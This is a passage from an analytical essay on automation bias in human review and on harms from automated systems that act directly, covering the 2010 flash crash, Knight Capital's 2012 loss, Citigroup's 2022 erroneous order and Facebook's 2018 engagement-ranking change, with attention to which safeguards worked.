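To turn that list into a weapon, somebody would need the materials, the skill and the intention. Getting the materials and skill is a real obstacle, although the researchers warned that commercial chemical synthesis has few checks. In this case the public was also protected because the researchers had no wish to hurt anyone. Leaving the decision to a person offers no protection against a user who wants a weapon, because that user decides what to do with the output.

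Ekins gives ten recommendations for preventing such misuse, including "Keep a human in the loop." Several others restrict who can use a model, for example by putting users on a waiting list or giving access only through an interface that the model's owner controls. The authors left some details out of the published study, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins still asks whether the work should have been done at all.

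### When people catch errors and when they approve them

Most users do not want a harmful output, so the more common danger is that they accept one by mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated advice over contrary evidence *automation bias*.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

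A radiologist who already knows the AI's answer is a much weaker check than a laboratory experiment. The radiologist looks at the same image the AI was given, and the AI's suggestion can influence what the radiologist sees in it. In an experiment, whether a protein attaches to its target doesn't depend on what the biologist expected. AlphaFold's users are well protected partly because they can compare its outputs with evidence it did not produce.

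The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, but wrong advice lowered it to well below the level they reached without any advice.

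Other evidence suggests that people do not simply approve whatever an AI recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rates of following incorrect advice were 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other.

This result is encouraging, but a reviewer who often rejects recommendations isn't necessarily judging them well. Rejecting every recommendation would block the harmful ones but make the system useless. A good reviewer has to reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, which requires independent evidence or expertise.

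The number of outputs also matters. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a day, 1 percent of them are harmful, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful ones. Twenty harmful recommendations still get through every day. If the reviewers are tired and catch only 20 percent, 80 get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes requiring a person's approval as the strongest form of control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Ben Green similarly argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

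To keep approval from becoming a formality, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have a workload that leaves time to think. It also recommends checking a sample of the approvals.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* discusses a 2021 study in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance on it. But people preferred and trusted the designs that did not make them decide first. An employer may also dislike the extra step, since it takes up time that the AI was supposed to save. Ngo expects the same pressure for efficiency to push people out of the loop altogether.

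## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: simple rules with direct market access

Trading programs act directly on the market, because an electronic exchange matches each order with a buyer or seller in a fraction of a second, before anyone can review it. The programs at the centre of the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's 2012 loss were also very simple.

### How selling moves a price

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The contract's value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Investors who fear their shares will fall can sell E-minis, because the seller gains when the index drops. Each contract was worth about $55,000 on the day of the crash.

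The exchange keeps an order book, which lists how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell and at what prices. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100 points, another 500 at 1,099.75, and 500 more at every quarter-point below that. An immediate order to sell 1,200 contracts fills all the buy orders at the first two prices and some at the third, so the price falls by half a point. If most buyers withdraw, leaving orders for only 50 contracts at each price, the same sale fills the orders at 24 prices and the price falls by 5.75 points.

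Traders call a market *liquid* when it has plenty of orders close to the current price. A sale that would barely move the price in a liquid market can cause a large fall in an illiquid one, even if the seller's program does the same thing in both.

### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The E-mini was losing liquidity well before the crash. Investors feared that a European government would default, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 2.5 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (2010). Orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

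At 2:32 a fund manager, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

Some of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. These trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

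The high-frequency traders soon held about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold roughly 2,000 of them, competing with the fund's program for buyers, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 percent, and outstanding buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

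At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold around 40,000 in the roughly six minutes afterward, while the price was rising. The program's selling was therefore not enough by itself to push the price down, because the price also depended on whether anyone was willing to buy.

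Individual shares had a second crisis just as the futures recovered. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically when prices moved unusually, and the people in charge had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected the prices were data errors, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. As firms withdrew from the market, the only bids left for some shares were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

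### Who lost money

The main indices closed only about 3 percent below the previous day's level, but in the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level. Many came from small investors' *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. An investor who had placed one to limit a loss could sell a $40 share for almost nothing.

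The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those at 2:40. They let the others stand, so an investor who sold a $40 share for $20 lost half its value to the buyer. Over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices, but for people whose sales at extreme prices were not cancelled, the crash was a harmful extremity in the sense defined earlier.

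### How the selling rule could feed on itself

The 9 percent rule has the sensible purpose of keeping a large seller from swamping the market, since a busy market can usually absorb more. But the program's own sales counted towards the volume it measured, and so did the trades in which other traders passed the contracts on to one another. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, concluded that this "hot potato" trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

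A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *B* be the number of contracts that the market would trade each minute without the program. Suppose each contract the program sells sets off *k* further trades as others pass it on. If the market traded *V* contracts in the last minute, the program sells 0.09*V* in this one, and the new volume is

*B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*

If volume settles, it must be the same from one minute to the next. Setting the expression equal to *V* and solving gives

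*V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*))

With *k* = 0, the volume settles at about 1.1*B*, so the program has little effect. With *k* = 5, it settles at about 2.2*B*. When *k* passes about 10, 0.09(1 + *k*) exceeds 1 and the volume grows by a larger amount each minute. The table starts from a volume of 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Minute | Volume, *k* = 0 | Volume, *k* = 5 | Volume, *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
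| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,900 | 15,400 | 21,700 |
| 2 | 10,981 | 18,316 | 35,389 |
| 3 | 10,988 | 19,891 | 51,405 |
| 4 | 10,989 | 20,741 | 70,144 |

In the last column, the program would sell 900 contracts in the first minute and more than 6,300 in the fifth. The growth stops when the program has sold its 75,000 contracts.

The model treats *k* as fixed and leaves out prices, so it cannot show how far the E-mini should have fallen. No one knows the true value of *k*, either. But the sale ran much faster than it would have in an ordinary market. On the three previous days, the E-mini traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, a program following a 9 percent rule would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to sell 75,000, whereas the actual program finished in about 20 minutes.

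Either of two small changes would have broken the loop, and neither requires a more intelligent program. If the program had sold a fixed 500 contracts a minute, a jump in volume would not have made it sell faster. If it had been set to stop selling once the price had dropped by 2 percent, it would have stopped roughly two minutes before the worst of the crash.

The program used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales, and the proxy failed when traders were only passing the same contracts among themselves. This partly supports the explanation that blames bad proxies, but the program wasn't designed to raise the volume. It only adjusted its selling to match. Russell's account of extreme settings is about optimizers, whereas this rule went to an extreme because its sales raised the volume, which made it sell more. Lanier described a similar loop in recommendation engines.

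The fund manager had made a sale of at least the same size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly by program, over about five hours, without causing a comparable crash. This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which the task stays the same and only the channel changes. But the earlier sale was about 15 times slower, and traders were unusually nervous on May 6, so the comparison cannot show how much the people involved helped prevent a crash, and they may have helped partly just by making the sale slower.

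### The high-frequency traders carried on as usual

After the crash, many investors blamed high-frequency trading. To test this, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every regular trade in the June 2010 E-mini from May 3 to May 6. Their data identified the buying and selling accounts, so they could follow more than 15,000 of them through the crash.

The researchers first picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day but held very little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash and, on average, end each day with a position of no more than 5 percent of its trading that day. Its position also had to stay steady from minute to minute. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200 of them, Market Makers. Each account kept its label on May 6, so its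 behaviour in the crash could not affect how it was classified.

The 16 busiest accounts made up about 34 percent of trading on the three earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how each group's holdings changed each second as the price moved. In a 2014 draft of the study, they estimated that on the earlier days the High Frequency Traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it stayed still, while the Market Makers sold about 14 more.

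If the high-frequency programs had malfunctioned or begun trading erratically, this pattern should have changed as the price fell. It didn't change significantly for the High Frequency Traders, but it did for the Market Makers, which fits the idea that they were struggling to keep up.

Neither group could have absorbed the fund's sale, because their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. While prices were falling, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 contracts more than other investors bought. Traders who could hold larger positions bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

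The normal behaviour of High Frequency Traders can still make a fall worse. They accounted for about 34 percent of the trades in which someone sold immediately to a waiting buyer, but their share rose to 55 percent just before the price dropped a step. They often used up the last buyers at a price. In a calm market this makes the price move a few milliseconds earlier, but in a falling market it removes buyers when they are scarcest. The 2014 draft therefore concludes that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

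These findings suggest that a direct channel does not lead to disaster by itself. The same 16 accounts traded in much the same way through the same channel on May 3, 4 and 5 without a crash. The findings also support the explanation that harm comes from other parties reacting. Each program followed its usual rule, and the extreme outcome came from the combination of a very large sale, few buyers and fast resellers. Testing any one of the programs alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

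### Other explanations for the crash

The regulators' account closely agrees with the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, but the two are not independent. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) based part of their September 2010 report on the study's first version. The trading records are confidential, and the CFTC later cut off academics' access to them, so other researchers probably cannot check the results directly.

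Eric Hunsader, the chief executive of the market-data firm Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blamed a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. He said the sale broke through ten levels of buyers' prices at once and set off so much repricing elsewhere that market-data systems could not keep up. Nanex also argued that the fund's program only posted offers and never sold directly to waiting buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the fund's trading data, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

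Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, propose a different cause, a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, when E-minis trade below the price of SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so a seller in Chicago can draw on buyers across the country. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this link had broken, which would have left the fund dependent on buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. This explanation does not absolve the fund's program, but it helps explain why the sale did so much damage.

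In 2015 the US government also accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", placing orders without intending to trade in order to make others think the price is about to move. *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (Peterson, 2015) reported that Sarao had allegedly posted large sell orders somewhat above the market price and made $40 million by spoofing the E-mini. The government's experts argued that the large imbalance between sell and buy orders helped push the price down.

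Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this argument with millisecond-level data on orders as well as completed trades. They found a heavy imbalance of sell orders far from the current price, as Sarao's alleged spoofing would produce. But on the days they sampled, such imbalances had little or no relation to what the price did next. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and found the data consistent with an explanation based on the fund's large sale.

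Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues concede that the spoofing could have driven other traders away if some trading programs were monitoring imbalances in orders far from the current price. They could not rule this out because they had no access to those programs' instructions.

Their order data came from the exchanges rather than the CFTC's confidential records, so their support for the regulators' main finding is more valuable than that of another study using the same records. They also compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. The E-mini followed a similar path that afternoon but did not crash. Fast, heavy traffic is therefore not enough to cause a crash, though it may well be necessary for one that lasts only a few minutes.

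### Did the five-second pause work?

The pause in E-mini trading was a safeguard against a chain reaction of stop orders. When the price falls far enough to trigger one stop order, the resulting sale can push it low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software paused trading if a series of stop orders would have moved the E-mini more than six points. For the next five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning.

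The pause in trading lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program. During the pause, new buyers could add their orders without competing to be first, and sellers could not take the few bids that were left. The price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, even though the fund's program was still selling, and the regulators credited the pause with helping the market recover.

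Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in SPY arrived later and later from about the time of the crash, so some traders were looking at out-of-date prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers may have come back because the label cleared up their confusion. The researchers call this idea preliminary and add that the pause may have been needed before the labels could be corrected.

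The two changes happened within moments of each other, and a single event is not enough to tell their effects apart. The pause is still the best evidence from that day that a safeguard outside the programs can limit the damage. It did not correct the fund's program or improve any other. But it covered only the E-mini, and shares without their own pause kept falling.

### Knight Capital: millions of orders from a dead program

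The Knight Capital failure began within a single firm, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for various exchanges. An order to buy 1,000 shares, for instance, might become ten orders for 100 shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS went wrong.

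The cause went back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending smaller orders if it ran, even when the customer's order was complete.

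In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened on August 1, orders with the switch turned on activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The server kept sending out orders after the customers' orders were complete because it could not detect that they had been filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight owned $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

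Power Peg did not optimize anything, so it had no objective that could leave out something people cared about. The proxy explanation would fit only if every programming error counted as a wrong objective, and then it would be true of every accident. Unlike the flash crash, the fault did not depend on other traders' reactions, although their trades must have affected the size of the loss. Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent, so some other investors paid too much for shares or sold them for too little.

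The same error would have been trivial if SMARS had printed its orders instead of sending them to the exchanges. A clerk entering each order by hand would presumably have asked why a customer who wanted 1,000 shares kept buying more.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Knight had several chances to catch the fault. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and included the message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

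After the opening, the unwanted shares began to pile up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Another control capped the price of an order relative to the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these had.

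People were supervising SMARS, and their attempt to repair it made the fault worse. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the cause while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Missing safeguards explain the Knight accident very well. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation could have prevented it. The regulator also blamed speed, writing that automated systems without controls can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A system's speed determines what counts as a safeguard. A supervisor who needs 45 minutes to work out how to stop the system might be adequate for a slow one, but could not protect Knight.

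SMARS normally handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. It also had direct market access and weak controls in the days before August 1, without an accident on this scale. That record counts against any claim that systems with direct access usually cause disasters. It supports the weaker claim that when such a system has a fault, nothing in the system itself limits the loss.

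### Citigroup in 2022: which limits held

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading business shows how much separate safeguards can do. On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

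The order-entry system showed the trader 711 warnings in a window where only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override, and others were *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss and did. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
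|---|---|---|
| Original order | none | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the execution system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $26 billion |
| Gradual selling, then cancellation | about $25 billion | $1.4 billion sold |

The execution program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so only a small part of the order had reached the exchanges when the trader cancelled it after 14 minutes. The program still sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times what the trader intended, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close.

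The automatic limits were far more reliable than the staff. Two hard blocks immediately stopped more than half the order, but the trader clicked through every warning that allowed it. The team watching the execution system that morning was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on any of 284 alerts. Another team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

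This record also complicates the distinction between direct channels and channels that work through people. A person formally approved the $196 billion order before it went to the execution program, but did so without real scrutiny, in a routine that involved clicking through many warnings.

Some automatic limits also failed. The London desk had no hard block on the total size of a group of orders, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The limit on each company's shares was $2 billion, too high to stop most of the orders. When markets became volatile early in the COVID pandemic, Citigroup had also loosened one of the controls that suspended orders, and it had not checked since whether the new level was effective. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million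 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### Safeguards added since 2010

The existing market-wide *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large fall, did not trigger on May 6, 2010, so US regulators and exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares. From June 2010, a trial rule stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In September they extended the trial to about 1,000 large companies' shares and some funds. Such a rule would have halted trading in Accenture at about $36 during its fall from $40 to one cent.

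They also introduced clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades. Many firms had told the regulators that they were reluctant to trade on May 6 because they did not know which trades would stand. A firm that bought a falling share and resold it might later learn that the exchange had cancelled only the purchase, leaving the firm owing shares. This uncertainty drove buyers away while prices were falling.

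In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers connected to a market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The market access rule already applied to Knight when SMARS failed. Before the accident, Knight had reviewed its controls and decided they complied, but it never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The error cost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed only that problem. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

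Sudden crashes have continued. In 2013 share prices plunged after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. In October 2014 similar turmoil hit the market for US government bonds, which many people considered one of the most liquid in the world. The newer limits apply to the size, price and pace of trading, so they would not stop programs that learned to coordinate while keeping every order within those limits.

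## Facebook's 2018 feed change: ranking posts by predicted engagement

A social media feed ranker acts directly on users, because its ranking reaches their screens before anyone has reviewed it. Its task is about as narrow as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero chooses from a list of legal moves, and a feed ranker sorts posts that other people have written but cannot write or reply to posts itself. In 2018 Facebook changed how its ranker scored posts, and the company's own researchers tracked the effects.

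### How a ranker sorts posts

Facebook's News Feed once showed the newest posts first. A ranked feed takes roughly five steps to decide the order.

1. The ranker collects the posts a user could see, such as those from friends, groups and pages the user follows.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. The ranker multiplies each chance by a weight, which is the number of points the company gives that action.
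4. It adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It sorts the posts and puts the highest score at the top.

For *m* kinds of action with chances *p* and weights *w*, the formula is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*p*ₘ

The score is the average number of points the company could expect from showing the post to many similar users. The predictions need a lot of data and computing power, but the weights are a short list of numbers that staff choose. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in a case against Facebook's parent company, Meta, testified that such algorithms pursue goals their developers set, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He said the same predictions could serve educational goals or what users say they value.

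In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee wrote that use fell immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. The presentation is among the documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress, and Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe it in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee thought ranking also changed what a Facebook friendship meant. If the ranker hides dull posts, adding a near-stranger as a friend has no downside, so people accumulate friends and bad content can spread farther. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

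### The "meaningful social interactions" formula

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interactions with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Facebook also had a business reason, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

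Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz give the point values in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

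Other multipliers depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook measured its success by these points and arranged the feed to earn as many as possible, so MSI was an objective in the sense defined earlier. It was also a proxy, because nobody can directly measure how meaningful a conversation is.

To see how the weights affect ranking, suppose Facebook could show a user either a friend's photo of a new dog or a post insulting people who live in the user's city.

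| Action | Dog photo: chance | Dog photo: points | Insulting post: chance | Insulting post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5% | 0.25 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | 0.75 | | 1.84 |

The insulting post scores much higher than the dog post, though the user is much more likely to respond to the dog post in some way. If every action were worth one point, the dog post would score 0.26 and the insulting post 0.15. The insulting post's lead comes mostly from comments, and an angry comment earns the same 30 points as a kind one.

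If a multiplier counted interactions between friends three times, the dog photo would score 2.25 and rank first. Facebook presumably hoped the formula would work this way, but it fails when the argument under the insulting post is also between friends.

In tests that Facebook ran in August 2018, the formula did much of what the company wanted. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers blamed the weight the formula gave to reshares, because they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

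### Publishers and parties change what they post

Predicted engagement was a doubtful proxy, which is a common problem. The ranker also influenced what people who post for a living posted, because they could see which posts did well.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while posts about self-care and animals struggled. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year, so he had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint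 seriously enough to flag it in a memo.

Political parties described the same pressure. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

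We can use the Polish figures to estimate roughly how much this adaptation matters. Suppose the ranker shows each negative post to twice as many people as each positive one (the factor of two is invented).

| | Share of posts that are negative | Share of views that are negative |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reach, before the party adapts | 50% | 50% |
| Double reach for negative posts, before the party adapts | 50% | 67% |
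| Double reach for negative posts, after the party adapts | 80% | 89% |
| Equal reach restored, party still posting as before | 80% | 80% |

The ranker alone raises the negative share of views from 50 to 67 percent, and the party's response raises it further to 89 percent. The last row shows that restoring equal reach would undo only a little of the increase until the party changed its habits again. If the party has changed its policies, those changes also affect people who have never used Facebook.

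The feed differs most from Go in that a ranker's past rankings influence what people choose to post, and so what it sorts next. AlphaZero's moves change the position on the board, but not the rules that decide which moves are legal. A feed ranker can give people a reason to write insults through the order in which it shows posts, without writing any itself.

The effect also makes the ranker hard to test. If Facebook tries a new formula on a small share of its users, a political party has little reason to rewrite its posts for them. Such a test, like most randomized experiments on feeds, mainly measures how readers respond to the existing supply of posts. The supply may change only after everyone has the new formula.

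Most of the evidence that producers adapted comes from interested parties describing their own behaviour, and a social media manager might well prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign. The security firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics and society over the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017. But that period began before Facebook announced the new formula, and the dispute over independence would have made people angrier anyway. Still, the accounts from several countries and from BuzzFeed agree on what the algorithm rewarded, and they match the incentives in the point table. They are good evidence that some producers adapted, but we can learn little from them about the total effect on politics.

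### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Researchers later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's score if the system predicted comments and shares farther along the chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank high in one person's feed because it was likely to start arguments in other people's feeds.

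Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other kinds of posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it reduced MSI by much.

People could change the ranker from outside, but that condition meant they judged changes partly by the same proxy the ranker was built to raise. Over a year later, in August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content.

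Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down the feed by cutting their scores, which often worked. For example, halving a score of 2 puts a post below one with a score of 1.5. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on the leaked documents, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. A percentage cut has the least effect on the posts with the most extreme scores, which most needed limiting. A cap would have bounded those scores, much as the hard blocks at Citigroup stopped orders whatever their size.

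The clearest improvement came from changing the weight of the angry reaction. Facebook had been giving every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. One employee had asked early on whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

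In the dog example, the same change would leave the insulting post on top. If five of the six percentage points for its reactions came from angry faces, its score would fall from 1.84 to 1.59, still far above the dog's 0.75 because of the comments. A real feed has many more posts with scores closer together, so a small cut in scores can reorder many of them.

The angry-reaction change is useful evidence for the explanation that the harm comes from bad proxies. The ranker kept the same narrow task, direct channel and billions of users, and only the weight on angry reactions in its objective changed. If the channel alone determined the harm, changing that weight should have made no difference. Knight Capital's accident is not evidence of this kind, because Power Peg had no objective to correct.

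### Facebook's reply

In response to the Journal's report, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company also said engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative, and that it was testing ways to show less political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which was why Facebook had a team working against such exploitation.

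The company's researchers had claimed that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding to it. Stone is right that the formula can't have started divisions that existed before it, but the researchers hadn't claimed that it did. Those older divisions are consistent with their claim, and probably gave the ranker more arguments to promote. Backstrom's remark comes closer to conceding the researchers' point, because parties that post attacks to gain reach are exploiting the optimization in the way he describes.

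It is harder to say whether the result was both extreme and harmful. A feed with more insults is unpleasant, but most users kept coming back, and nobody has measured how much the 2018 change harmed them. Courts have since examined more serious harms to young users, but those cases concern whole platforms rather than the feed's ranking formula.

### The 2026 cases over young users

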